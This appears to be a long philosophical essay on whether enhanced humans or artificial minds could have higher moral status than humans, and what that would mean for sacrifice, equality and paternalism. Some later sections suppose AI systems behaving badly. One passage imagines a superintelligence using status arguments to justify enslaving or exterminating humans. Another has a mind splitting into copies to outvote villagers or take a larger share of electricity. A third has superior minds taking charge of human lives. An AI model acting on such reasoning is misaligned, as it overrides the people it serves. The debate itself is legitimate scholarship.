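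Douglas thinks this reassurance fails because the woman should be concerned about her immunity to permissible harm, and she could lose some of it while her status stayed the same. On McMahan's figures, it would still take saving about a thousand people like her to justify killing her, but saving 900 supra-persons might be enough, so others could permissibly kill her in one more situation. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, calls this loss of immunity a "metaharm" because it makes other harms permissible.

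His example there is that most adults think they are entitled to set up democratic institutions that exclude children and are too complex for some cognitively disabled people to take part in. Superenhanced beings might be equally entitled to set up institutions too complex for us. Buchanan had this worry too. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de‑enhancer* (Gray, 2020) explains that Buchanan compared it to a card game in which people who want to play bridge may leave out those who can manage only Go Fish. Buchanan therefore accepted that we might lose something if superior beings existed, but he did not think we would lose our moral status.

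### Supreme emergencies and supreme opportunities

Agar expects the loss to be much larger than McMahan's figures suggest. McMahan was discussing supreme emergencies, the rare cases in which killing someone is the only way to prevent a disaster, as with the reactor that threatened to destroy a town. If post-persons took priority over us only in these emergencies, Agar thinks we might feel adequately compensated by the scientific and economic progress that such clever fellow citizens would bring.

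Agar is more worried about supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit. These are common, at least where animals are concerned. People eat animals because meat is tasty and nutritious, and they perform painful and lethal experiments on them for clues about human diseases. Researchers use monkeys because monkeys are related to us, and post-persons descended from humans might find us just as useful for studying their own diseases. Agar adds that they would probably find uses for us that we cannot foresee, since humans have found uses for many things that apes ignore. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts that enhanced minds will use all the matter and energy in the universe for thinking, which Agar points out could include the matter in our bodies.

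The line between emergencies and opportunities is not entirely clear. Agar treats medical research as an opportunity, but a cure for a fatal disease prevents deaths just as stopping the reactor does. Perhaps the difference is that the townspeople would have been fine without the accident, while the patients are already ill. But then the distinction depends on what counts as being fine. Beings who normally lived for a thousand years might see a disease that killed them at two hundred as an emergency, so their emergencies might not be rare.

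People seem to draw such a line, at least among humans. Many would sacrifice the reactor workers, but almost nobody would let researchers kill a few healthy people to find a cure for a common disease, however many patients would benefit. Whether post-persons would be permitted to do this to us depends on why we may not do it to one another.

### Why persons may not be sacrificed for benefits

Agar considers two explanations for why persons are protected from being used to provide benefits. On what might be called the intrinsic reading, persons have this protection because of what they are in themselves, for instance because they are capable of practical reason. On the ranking reading, they have it because nobody else involved has a higher moral status. The two readings have had the same implications in every case so far, since no human has met a being of higher status, but their implications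 would differ if one arrived. Creating post-persons would not make anyone else incapable of practical reason, so on the intrinsic reading we would be as well protected as we are now. On the ranking reading, we would lose the protection immediately, because we would no longer have the highest status.

Agar favours the ranking reading because of how we treat beings below us. We feed carrots to rabbits, but we would not do the reverse even if carrots could eat. We experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for people. Wherever there is a gap in status, sacrificing the lower being to benefit the higher one seems permissible, so he expects the same to hold between us and post-persons.

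These examples don't support one reading over the other. Carrots and monkeys rank below the beings that benefit, but they also lack practical reason, so someone who accepted the intrinsic reading would also expect them to be unprotected. Similarly, if a theatre lets celebrities take the seats of people who came in without tickets, we can't infer that it would let them take the seats of people who paid.

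A better test would be a case in which only animals' interests are at stake. Suppose a vet wants to protect wild rabbits from a disease and tries a vaccine on twenty captive rabbits, some of which will die. No person stands to gain, so rabbits have the highest status of all those whose interests are at stake. If having the highest status were enough for protection, this experiment would be as wrong as a lethal experiment on people. Yet hardly anyone who accepts animal experiments would object to it. Agar could reply that protection requires both practical reason and the highest status. That would explain why the rabbits aren't protected, but it would leave him without any evidence from animals for the status requirement, because every animal he mentions already lacks practical reason.

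The ranking reading also gives an odd account of ordinary wrongs. We explain why a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for his organs by saying that the visitor has a life of his own and has not agreed to give it up. We don't mention the absence of higher beings. Agar suggests that we could keep all of Kant's conclusions about the incomparable value of persons for the situations that most interested him, and amend them only where post-persons are involved. But Kant did consider higher beings, in his essay on Genesis, and denied that they could treat humans however they pleased, so the amendment would give up something he thought followed from the value of persons.

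The intrinsic reading does not make us completely safe, however. If practical reason protects the reactor workers only up to a point, it may protect us only up to a point from post-persons who have a great deal to gain. Douglas suggested to Agar that if the gap in status were small, it might matter only in supreme emergencies. Agar replied that each weak threshold covers a wide range of capacities, so one level is likely to differ greatly from the next. In his language school example, two students who barely differ can end up in classes with very different lessons. That does little harm in a school, but critics of thresholds object to it when lives are at stake. If crossing a threshold can change status only moderately, Douglas's suggestion is more plausible.

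### Needy beings that nobody has to create

Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons. He assumes that they would arrive in an orderly way and that the resulting "mixed societies" would respect everyone's moral status. Humans sacrificed by post-persons would then have no complaint against them, but they could complain about the people who decided to create post-persons. He compares this to climate change. Even if governments one day divided the remaining farmland fairly, people who went hungry could still blame the earlier generations whose emissions had made it scarce.

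He describes post-persons as "especially morally needy beings", whose needs would take precedence over ours once they existed. But we have no obligation to create them, and if we don't, their needs will never arise. Similarly, parents must feed a child once it is born, but they had no duty to conceive it. A couple who could feed another child only by starving the ones they have should not conceive one.

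"Needy" is slightly misleading, since post-persons need not have more needs than we do. Agar worries that their needs would come first. But new claimants can be a burden even if their needs take no priority. In the 2011 discussion of his essay at the National Humanities Center, Sandler held that the presence of enhanced people would not in itself be a moral problem, but that it could be wrong to bring about certain situations intentionally, "either by creating demands or reducing resources". For example, a city that invited far more newcomers than its hospitals could treat would let down its current patients, even though the newcomers would be their equals.

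Agar also argues that humans would get little in return for their losses. Monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, but we would not give a monkey an expensive new treatment ahead of a human patient. Builders with a new construction technique would not use it to make stimulating homes for sheep while people were badly housed. Likewise, Agar expects post-persons to help us only after meeting all their own needs. Our best hope would be a future rich enough to satisfy everyone's interests at once.

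He is not certain that any of this will happen. But he thinks the consequences would be so bad that it would be wrong not to try to prevent them, even if they are only moderately likely.

### Whether the harm could be compensated or outweighed

Douglas objects that Agar has forgotten his own assumption that post-persons would treat us only in justified ways. Agar bases his prediction of how we would fare on how animals have fared among humans, who frequently mistreat them. The relevant comparison is with a world in which people treated animals exactly as they should. Whether monkeys would be worse off there than in a world without people depends on how much compensation people would owe them. If people owed them a great deal, monkeys might lose nothing overall.

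Agar could answer that he chose examples he considers justified, since he thinks it is right, and not merely usual, to treat human patients before monkeys. But many people who agree with him would say that we owe a monkey something once we have given it a disease for our own benefit, perhaps a comfortable retirement. If so, post-persons would owe at least as much to the humans they experimented on, though they could not compensate anyone who died in the experiment.

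Agar's examples better support the worry that post-persons would be likely to sacrifice us, whether or not they would be justified. Sparrow thinks this likelihood matters most. Humans abuse animals "to a grotesque degree", including primates with as good a claim to personhood as many humans have. Agar excluded this danger from his argument, but anyone deciding whether to create post-persons would have to consider it. Terrill suggests that the prospect of unequal immunity may be a reason to strengthen the protections of beings with lower moral status. If our successors were going to learn from our example, we might then have a selfish reason to treat animals better.

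Some humans might also be worse off without post-persons. Persson's commentary *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) disputes only Agar's claim about bad consequences. Persson and Savulescu had argued that people need moral enhancement to stop them from destroying one another. Persson infers that humans would benefit in the long run from living with "morally wiser post-persons who can help them avoid catastrophe" (quoted in Catholic Exchange's *Dangerous*). A being with higher status need not be wiser, but if post-persons were, Agar would have to count the lives they saved as well as the lives they took.

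Douglas considers a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any policy that carries a serious risk, whatever its benefits. The principle fails if every option carries a serious risk, since it then forbids all of them. Enhancement might make some people easier to sacrifice, but without enhancement humanity might fail to deal with climate change before it does enormous damage. Agar does not state so strong a principle, and he could say that we should get help from enhanced people without creating post-persons. But his appeal to moderate probabilities still requires him to compare the risks of enhancement with the risks of forgoing it.

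Douglas thinks it might be permissible to create post-persons even if doing so left humans worse off overall. He imagines a world with all the animals that now exist but no people, where a god-like observer must decide whether to add people. They would make life worse for the other animals, partly by making them easier to sacrifice, but many people would have rich and fulfilling lives. It is not at all clear to Douglas that adding them would be wrong. If the value of human lives could outweigh uncompensated harm to animals, the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh uncompensated harm to us.

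We are not neutral judges of this case, because we benefited from the observer's decision. It may also matter that the observer is not one of the animals. If the animals could vote, we would not blame them for voting against us. We also do not generally let people harm others to create new lives. A company may not poison a village's well to build a town elsewhere, even if thousands of children will be born there and live happily. Douglas could reply that the company violates the villagers' rights, whereas creating someone with stronger claims than theirs does not in itself violate anyone's rights. This difference seems real, but it may not satisfy someone who expects to be sacrificed later.

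Douglas adds that post-persons might be enhanced humans. If they remained the same individuals after enhancement, they would have benefited from becoming harder to justify sacrificing. Agar considers only people who remain unenhanced.

Douglas also argues that the overall distribution of immunity need not get worse. Suppose four people each have an immunity of 10 on some scale. Two of them become post-persons and rise to 14, while the other two fall to 8. The total rises from 40 to 44, so the distribution is better if we care about the total, but worse if we care about equality or about those with the least immunity. If we count animals too, however, mice have far less immunity than the unenhanced people, and the change may make no difference to mice. If all four people were enhanced, their immunity could be equal again. Much therefore depends on who could get the enhancement and what would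 happen to people who refused it.

### Gray's reversal

Agar and Douglas assume that if enhanced beings differed from us in moral status, theirs would be higher. Gray argues that it would be lower. He expects the radically enhanced to have direct control over their mental states. Researchers can already change how mice feed and hunt by shining light on altered brain cells. Gray imagines people with optical fibres throughout their brains and a small computer that lets them choose a calm or energetic mood, or block pain before they feel it. He admits that the technology is a long way off.

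Such people would be much less vulnerable than we are, and Gray thinks that moral status depends on vulnerability. The more susceptible a being is to physical or mental harm, the more protection it should have, and so the higher its status. He gives the example of a patient who needs an organ, with volunteers ready to donate at two equally safe hospitals. One hospital refuses to use anaesthetics or painkillers, so the organ should clearly come from the other. A post-person who could switch off her pain and dread is like a donor at the hospital with anaesthetics, so we should ask her to donate before we ask an ordinary person.

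Gray applies the same reasoning to a sinking ship. McMahan's view seems to imply that enhanced passengers should board the lifeboats first, but Gray would have them board last, because they could drown without fear and without feeling the icy water. He adds that their greater capacities would have let them experience more of life than unenhanced people of the same age, so they would already have had more of their fair share. Gray still thinks it would be wrong to throw them overboard on a whim, because they would be highly inviolable, though less so than we are.

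Gray has a good point about pain. If one of two people must have an operation without anaesthetic, it should be the one who will not feel it. But this shows only that they have different amounts at stake. Some people are born unable to feel pain because of a mutation in a gene that Gray mentions as a possible target for enhancement. We might reasonably ask one of them to pick up a hot pan, but we don't think they have a weaker right to life than the rest of us. Nor is it easier to justify sacrificing a patient while she is under anaesthetic. Drowning is bad mostly because it ends a person's life, and a fearless passenger with centuries ahead of her may lose more life than anyone else on the ship.

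His argument does create a difficulty for Agar, though, because the enhanced might not be very needy if they could relieve their own distress at will. The difficulty is only partial, since they could still die of diseases that experiments on humans might cure. Gray also thinks the enhanced would be patient enough to play Go Fish with us happily for much longer than an adult can with children, and that this patience and their better reasoning would make them unlikely to believe their rights were superior to ours.

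### Taking the human side

Humans facing a superior being might decide that its rank did not matter to them. Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* is the best-known defence of favouring our own kind. He thought that the universe had no point of view from which human beings could be important, but that they are naturally important to us, since we are human. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking about their mental capacities.

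Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replied that the two work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely thought it enough to say that someone was black, so they rationalised their racism with false claims about intelligence or character. But "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself. Williams conceded that this might only show how deep the prejudice goes. He also thought it significant that we have only had to justify it to a few human reformers, because other animals cannot ask for justifications.

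If we told a post-person that we were saving a man because he was one of us, she could say that she was saving someone else because he was one of her own kind. On Williams's view, there would be no neutral standpoint from which to settle the matter. We would then not have to accept our place in a hierarchy like Agar's, but we could also give her no reason to care what happened to us.

Savulescu replied to Williams in a 2009 essay on the moral status of enhanced beings, defending personism, the view that what matters morally is being a person, not being human. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) repeat his main example in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, in which the human beings in the burning building are permanently unconscious. Few people would then want to send every available rescuer, so it seems we were responding to personhood all along. They also think that if we could save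 only one of a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent extraterrestrial who was a person, we would have to save the extraterrestrial.

Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, argues that Savulescu's attack on Williams is misguided. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers several of Savulescu's complaints, including that Williams ignored the arbitrariness of species membership. A defender of Williams could also say that the unconscious humans are a special case, because rescuing someone who will never wake up may be pointless, whatever group she belongs to. But that reply does not help with the choice between the human and the extraterrestrial if we are supposed to favour humans simply because they are human.

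Pugh and colleagues allow for a weaker loyalty to fellow humans. If the human in the fire is also a person, they find it at least plausible that we may save him rather than the extraterrestrial, much as a man may save his drowning brother before two strangers. They suggest that this is better than favouring one's own race because humans developed the capacities that make them persons together, over a shared history. They grant that this explanation is only a sketch and that the loyalty might be a prejudice after all. In any case, it would be weak and would apply only once we had met our more stringent duties to persons of other kinds.

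This sort of loyalty would let us save the human from the fire if the post-person were our equal. Humans would need its protection most if she had a higher status, but then our duty to save her would presumably be among the more stringent duties that come before loyalty. Post-persons descended from us would also share most of the history that Pugh and colleagues appeal to, and might have as good a claim to our loyalty as our neighbours do.

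Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), published by a group that defends animal experiments, imagines highly intelligent aliens called Gorgons. It argues that if they were moral they would not experiment on us, because even humans have thought of a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations. For the case in which they are malevolent and attack, it borrows Williams's question, "Which side are you on?" Williams himself did not think that loyalty to humans had to wait for such an attack.

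We may resist malevolent aliens, since anyone may resist an unjust attack. It is much harder to say whether we may resist aliens who are just, or who, as Williams put it, have a point of view on our activities that we could respect. Agar would say that we had no complaint against such aliens, but that would not mean we had to cooperate with them. For example, even if it is permissible to sacrifice a reactor worker to save a town, few people would condemn his wife for hiding him.

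## How artificial minds change the question

Most of the post-persons in this debate are enhanced humans. They have human ancestors, they feel pain, they are easy to count, and nobody doubts that they matter morally. It is uncertain whether any of this would be true of an artificial mind.

Some of the arguments apply to artificial minds almost unchanged. McMahan defines supra-persons by their capacities, Kant wrote about rational beings of any rank, and Buchanan gives high status to anyone who can answer for what they do. None of these accounts requires the superior being to have a human body. Other arguments depend on ancestry. Agar feared that post-persons would experiment on us because their bodies resembled ours, but an AI would have no diseases of its own to study in us. Douglas pointed out that some humans might become post-persons and share in the gains, which is less likely if engineers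 build the superior beings from scratch.

### What an AI is owed and how it treats us

An AI's moral status is a separate question from how it regards humans, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019) draws a related distinction between what machines owe humans and what humans owe superintelligent machines.

Suppose a hospital allocates beds with a program that feels nothing. Its designers could make it give every patient's recovery the same weight, or multiply each patient's claim by an intelligence score, as Professor Rush of Knowersville might have wanted. With the second design, the hospital would treat low scorers as inferiors, even though the program had no moral standing. We can therefore ask how AI systems will treat us without first settling whether they are conscious. Conversely, a conscious AI with full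 moral status might despise us, as many slaveholders despised the people they enslaved.

*The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* gives a reason to resist part of this. It argues that recognising another person requires voluntariness, a capacity for consciousness and mutuality, and that chatbots lack all three. On this view, even the fairer hospital program does not regard anyone as an equal, and only allocates beds as someone who did might. This seems right about consciousness, but less so about voluntariness. A woman brought up to believe in equality may be unable to see other people as anything else, and her respect is not worth less for that. But the program's behaviour protects patients who need a bed, whether or not the program respects them.

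### Present opinion on AI moral standing

Experts disagree about whether AI systems could have moral standing, largely because they disagree about consciousness. In *New Paper in Draft* (2026), Schwitzgebel contrasts "biologicists", who think consciousness depends on biological details, with functionalists, who think the right organisation is enough in any material. He thinks nobody knows who is right. In a book chapter included in *Twenty Years of The Splintered Mind* (2026), he cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which the figure for conscious AI was 25 per cent within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reviews recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, who all argue that artificial entities do or might deserve much more moral consideration than they get. By contrast, *The need for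 an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* assumes that AI systems will not be sentient in the foreseeable future and therefore lack moral status.

This uncertainty creates a problem that does not arise with enhanced humans. Sebo contrasts two responses. On the expected weight view, we multiply the chance that a being matters by how much it would matter, so an AI with a one in ten chance of being our equal would get a tenth of a person's consideration. People would then treat it as lower in rank even if it were our equal. On the precautionary view, we assume that a being matters if it might matter, so we could sacrifice people for machines that feel nothing. Schwitzgebel takes this danger seriously.

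Even a small chance that artificial minds exist can matter if there could be enough of them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a planet covered in servers that have a 1 per cent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissfully happy minds. The expected number of minds is then a trillion, more than a hundred times the number of humans alive. They disagree about what follows. One is tempted to think that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather revise any principle that implied this.

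### Schwitzgebel's three routes

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might have higher moral standing than ours. The first is to have much more of something that already matters, which might be pleasure for a utilitarian, reason for a Kantian, or the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play for others. Engineers could perhaps give an AI far more of these than any human brain could support. But Schwitzgebel thinks there is plausibly a level of each that is enough for full moral status, in which case a being far above that level would still be our equal.

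He suggests another way around this obstacle, besides a difference in degree so great that it became a difference in kind. The being might have the same formal status as us but more weight in practice, as humans have over mice on a utilitarian view. But that would make it one of Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries, which do not really have a higher status. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong share McMahan's suspicion that it is self-serving to put the highest threshold just beneath ourselves.

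The second route is to have a morally important capacity that we cannot conceive of. An artificial mind seems more likely than an enhanced human brain to have one, because its design need not resemble ours.

The third route depends on the difficulty of counting beings, and it does not require a being to be better than us at anything.

### A mind that splits into a hundred copies

Schwitzgebel is attracted to the principle that each person counts for one. He imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies whenever it likes and later merge again, completely or in part. Suppose such a monster lives in a village with sixty human voters, who all oppose a new road that it wants. On the morning of the vote it splits, and every copy votes for the road. By evening the copies have merged into one mind, which remembers voting a hundred times. If each copy was a person, the humans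 lost fairly by 100 votes to 60, but if there was only ever one person, it was entitled to one vote and the humans should have won.

Counting the copies separately would let the mind win any vote by splitting beforehand. Humans can also outnumber their neighbours by having children, but it takes about eighteen years to raise a voter, and the children may vote against their parents. Making the copies always share one vote would be unfair if they never merged, because after thirty years they would have different jobs, friends and opinions. Identical twins develop from one embryo, and each of them gets a vote. The copies seem to become a hundred people somewhere between one day and thirty years after the split, but it is hard to see what would justify choosing any particular day.

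The best way to count also seems to depend on what is at stake. If all hundred copies are in pain, there are a hundred pains, and a doctor has a reason to relieve each of them. But if an accident destroys one copy an hour after the split, the others still have all its memories except those of the last hour. The loss may be more like a blackout than a death, although the copy about to be destroyed might regard it as a death. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* describes a similar problem for an AI restored from a backup. Whether it is the same person as before depends on how much has changed, which is a matter of degree, but we ordinarily think someone either is the same person or is not.

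The count can matter a great deal to the humans involved. In the earlier example, a human and a digital mind share 101 units of electricity a month. If the mind counts as *k* persons and everyone gets an equal share, the human gets 101/(*k* + 1) units. She gets 50.5 if the mind counts as one person, about 9.2 if it counts as ten, and 1 if it counts as a hundred. By splitting on the day of the distribution and merging the day after, the mind could follow the rule of equal shares and still leave her with as little as she got when the aim was the greatest total well-being.

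In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) compares such minds with utility monsters, which are a problem for theories that add up benefits. People who worry about utility monsters often appeal to individual rights, but he points out that rights require stable, countable persons to hold them. McMahan assumes that saving about a thousand people could justify killing one. On that assumption, a mind that somebody was about to destroy could split into a thousand, and if every copy counted, killing a human to save it would become permissible. Few people would accept that a mind could weaken someone else's right to life by splitting.

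Range properties can explain why every person counts equally, but they can't be used to determine how many persons there are. A village could adopt a convention that copies may vote separately once they have, for instance, lived apart for a year and promised not to merge. This might work for votes, since the voting age is also partly conventional, but it would be strange if a similar convention determined whether destroying a copy was murder.

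It is also doubtful that this third route leads to a higher status. If the mind counts as a hundred persons, they outnumber the human, but each is only her equal. The mind would have something more like a higher status if it counted as one being with more than one being's claims. Schwitzgebel suggests that this might be the right way to think about a very large mind whose many overlapping parts together matched the abilities of several humans but could not be divided neatly into separate persons. He is more cautious about a fission-fusion monster, describing its standing as perhaps partly superhuman.

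### A status that depends on conduct

In these cases a being's status depends on what it is or how many such beings exist. Braus proposes in *Moral status, suffering, and compassion* (*Ethics & Bioethics*, 2025) that status should also depend on what the being does. On his account, both how much a being can suffer and how reliably it reduces suffering overall determine its status.

Braus reasons as a consequentialist. He argues that we should prioritize a chimpanzee over a pile of rocks because doing so leads to less suffering, and that for the same reason we should prioritize beings whose existence reliably reduces suffering. He imagines angels who can suffer exactly as much as we can but are much better at helping others, and concludes that they would have higher moral status than we do. If some of them became diseased and began to cause suffering, their status would fall to ours and then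 below that of any animal. It could even become negative, lower than that of something that feels nothing, which would justify others in confining or killing them.

He applies this to artificial superintelligence. He argues that if status depended only on sentience, an AI far more sentient than us might stand as far above us as we stand above dogs or even ants. It could then use that difference to excuse enslaving or exterminating us. On his own view, an AI that caused needless suffering would lose status, and people could justifiably shut it down.

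This departs from basic equality among humans as well as between humans and AI, because Braus thinks that individual humans range from well above other animals to below them. In a lifeboat he would keep a doctor longer than a farmer and sacrifice a violent psychopath before a guide dog. He recognises that governments might use the idea of negative status against prisoners, dissidents or minorities, but replies that his theory judges individuals by what they do, not by the groups they belong to. That would rule out some persecution, but a government that ranked its citizens individually by their usefulness would still deny that they were equals.

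A simpler explanation for the doctor's priority is that the other passengers need her. They have a reason to save her for their own sake, whatever her moral status, just as they would have a reason to keep a box of bandages on board. We also don't need the idea of negative status to justify shutting down a dangerous AI, since people may use force to stop a murderer without denying that he is their equal.

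The theory may not protect humans well either. A superintelligence that cured diseases and prevented wars might outrank us on both of Braus's criteria. It could also use his theory to justify acting against us. Braus holds that people who knowingly support factory farming lower their own moral status, and that this justifies taking action against them. A compassionate superintelligence that agreed with him might decide that a large share of humans rank below the animals they eat.

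### Respect between persons with little in common

Even if humans and AI persons were equals, they might find it hard to live together. *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an article in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, begins with the natural thought that we would have the same reasons for mutual respect and tolerance with persons of another species as we have with one another. It questions whether we can safely extend this to AI persons, whose nature might be so different from ours that the two groups could not live peacefully in the same place.

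The article's subtitle, "The Shylock Syndrome", refers to *The Merchant of Venice*, in which Shylock argues that a Jew is like a Christian because both bleed when pricked and die when poisoned. An AI person might not bleed, grow old or need food, and with backups it might not fear death as we do. It could not learn what hurts us by considering what hurts itself, and we would be equally poor judges of what hurts it. Treating others as we would like them to treat us is a less useful rule when they want very different things.

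The article also cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand him. If we could not understand AI persons at all, we could not exchange reasons with them, so we would lack Buchanan's basis for equality with them. Such a complete failure of understanding seems less likely with systems that learn from human writing than with visitors from another planet, since the systems at least use our words, though they might still care about very different things.

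None of this shows that the two groups would be unequal. Suppose AI persons needed to keep a region so cold and dry that no human could survive there. The two groups might have to live apart, like neighboring nations, and each could still regard the other as its equal. But we should not expect familiarity and shared needs to support that equality as they do among humans.

### Abilities that do not rise together

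Many arguments about post-persons rely on a single scale of minds, with animals at the bottom, humans in the middle and superior beings at the top. DeGrazia's post-persons fit this scale fairly well because they surpass us in nearly everything that might matter. Artificial systems often don't fit it, because they can surpass us in one ability and lack others. Chess programs, for example, have been able to beat the best human players for decades but cannot keep a promise or comfort a child.

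A hypothetical AI might score 10,000 for reasoning, 80 for accountability and 0 for the capacity to feel, where a typical human scores 100 for each. Its moral status relative to a human's would depend on how we use the scores.

| What determines status | Human | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores | 100 | 3,360 | The AI is far above the human |
| At least 50 for accountability | Qualifies | Qualifies | They are equals |
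| At least 50 for all three | Qualifies | Does not qualify | The AI lacks the human's status |
| Score for feeling alone | 100 | 0 | The AI has no standing |

We therefore need to know which capacities matter, and how to combine them, before we can say whether this AI exceeds us by more than we exceed the animals, as McMahan's definition of a supra-person requires. Our comparisons with animals always depended on this too. Dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, but nobody thinks this raises their status. But the problem was easier to overlook when the imagined beings were better than us at everything relevant. Uneven abilities pose the least difficulty for Buchanan's view, because it bases status only on whether a being has enough of one capacity.

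Unevenness does not necessarily make the AI our equal, even if neither of us outranks the other overall. If the AI were exactly equal to us on a scale of this kind, the slightest improvement in its reasoning would put it ahead. But a slight improvement would probably change nothing between beings that cannot be ranked, just as a poet who is neither better nor worse than a certain sculptor does not overtake him by improving one line. In any case, a later AI might surpass us in every capacity that matters.

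People also tend to assume that intelligence and morality go together. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) tested this in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In one, 695 people in the United Kingdom read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in intelligence or morality. Participants who read that Tom or OmegaAI was highly intelligent also expected him or it to be more moral. In another study, 739 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that greatly increased one of these traits. When intelligence rose to a superhuman level, morality ratings on a seven-point scale rose by 0.22 points for Tom and about 1.11 points for OmegaAI. The increase in intelligence also made people trust the AI more, but not the man.

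These studies measured people's expectations, not the behaviour of intelligent machines. But they suggest that many people would be too ready to believe a superior AI about its own moral status, as Agar thinks we should believe post-persons. Myers and Everett contrast this readiness with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goals. Not everyone accepts the thesis. Socrates thought that nobody knowingly does wrong, and some philosophers hold that any rational being who recognises a moral reason will be moved by it. The thesis also allows intelligence and good conduct to go together in practice. Myers and Everett report that more capable AI models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety training. An equally intelligent system without that training might have no regard for human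 beings.

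## Whether a far more capable mind could treat humans as equals and not as wards

A superior mind that had full regard for humans might still run their lives, as loving parents run their children's. DeGrazia mentions stopping his young daughter from drinking alcohol and dragging his dog to the vet. He does both for their own good, and neither raises the serious moral issue it would with a competent adult. He adds that this contrast between adults and dogs need not reflect a difference in moral status, since the same contrast exists between adults and young children.

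A ward can therefore be a moral equal. The daughter lacks authority, meaning the right to have her decision stand even when someone else would have decided better. Adults care a great deal about having this authority. Suppose a superior mind would never sacrifice a woman for its own benefit, but would choose her job, husband and medicines. She would probably not feel that it treated her as an equal, and proving that they had the same moral status would not show that she was entitled to make these choices herself.

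### Wikler's argument

Courts and families have often stopped people with mild intellectual disabilities from signing contracts, marrying or refusing medical treatment, on the grounds that they understand less than the people who overrule them. But most people also understand less than the exceptionally gifted. In "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded" (1979), whose title uses the standard term of the time, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked why the gifted may not overrule everyone else if a difference in intelligence justifies such interference.

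Wikler returned to the question in a 2009 chapter, "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement". He argued that if most people were cognitively enhanced, they would be justified in restricting the civil liberties of the unenhanced minority for its own good, just as the majority is now justified in restricting the liberties of people it judges incompetent. The argument relies only on a principle that most of us already accept, and doesn't depend on the enhanced majority having a higher moral status or selfish motives.

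### Two accounts of competence

Much depends on what it means to be competent, and Wikler distinguishes two accounts. On the relative account, a person's competence depends on how she compares with others. On the threshold account, a person is competent if she can manage the ordinary tasks of life, such as keeping a job, understanding a lease and following a doctor's instructions. Further ability does not make her more competent.

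Suppose running one's own life requires a competence score of 60, a typical woman scores 100 and a superior mind scores 10,000. On the relative account, the mind could take charge of her life, but so could a neighbour who scored 120, and the mind could itself come under the guardianship of one that scored a million. On the threshold account, she and the mind are both fully competent, and the mind's higher score gives it no right to command her. The threshold account fits what people believe much better, since nobody thinks that professors may manage their neighbours' savings.

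*Epistocratic Paternalism*, which compares paternalism with political rule by the wise, combines the two ideas. It argues that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge of someone, but that doing so is plausibly justified if that person's competence is low enough and whoever takes charge would do sufficiently better. A superior mind would do better than the woman at almost everything, so she is protected only because her score of 100 is not low enough to justify taking charge of her.

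Now suppose superior minds rebuild society for their own convenience. Contracts have ten thousand clauses, because the minds can read them in a second. A clinic offers each patient forty thousand treatments, with risks that interact over decades. Ordinary decisions now require a score of 150. The woman still scores 100 and can do everything she could before, but she is now incompetent on the threshold account. The mind may now take charge of her on either account.

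Wikler recognised that a threshold of this kind depends on how people live. He contrasted a farm with a modern city, where intelligence is a bigger advantage. The threshold can rise without anyone intending it. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, by Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, considers the objection that cognitive enhancement would make citizens better at understanding political problems but would also speed up science, creating harder problems that even cleverer citizens might struggle to keep up with. The gap could also widen if people's abilities decline. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* observes that advanced societies seem to require more and more cognitive capacity, while ageing populations may have less of it.

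If the demands of life rose gradually, some humans would become incompetent before others. Suppose people's capability scores range from 60 to 140, and the demands start at 60 and rise by 10 a year. The least capable people would become incompetent in the first year, the typical woman in the fifth, and the most capable only in the ninth. For eight years, some humans could therefore claim to be the proper guardians of others.

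Some theories would raise the threshold even if society stayed the same. DeMarco (2002), in *Competence and Paternalism*, criticises several bioethicists, including Buchanan, over a sliding scale on which riskier choices require greater competence. On this scale, a patient might be competent to accept a vaccine but not to refuse an urgent operation. A superior mind would notice risks in many choices that look harmless to us, such as where to live or whom to marry. If it applied the scale, it might find us incompetent to make most of the decisions we care about.

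### Gentzel's liberal reply

In 2023 the philosopher Michael Gentzel answered Wikler with what he calls the Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive "Normals". He holds that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to do this to people of normal ability. This seems right as long as life requires 60, because the woman is then competent, and liberals do not think a competent adult needs permission from somebody cleverer.

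It is less clear that the argument survives the change to 150. If competence means being able to handle the ordinary decisions of one's society, the woman is no longer competent, and Gentzel's own principle would permit the minds to restrict her liberty. Appealing to normal ability does not settle the matter, because what is normal can change too. John Stuart Mill, the best-known liberal opponent of paternalism, made an exception for children because, according to *Weak Paternalism*, he believed they lack certain capacities that normal adults have. In a population of mostly superior minds, a human of forty would also lack capacities that normal adults have.

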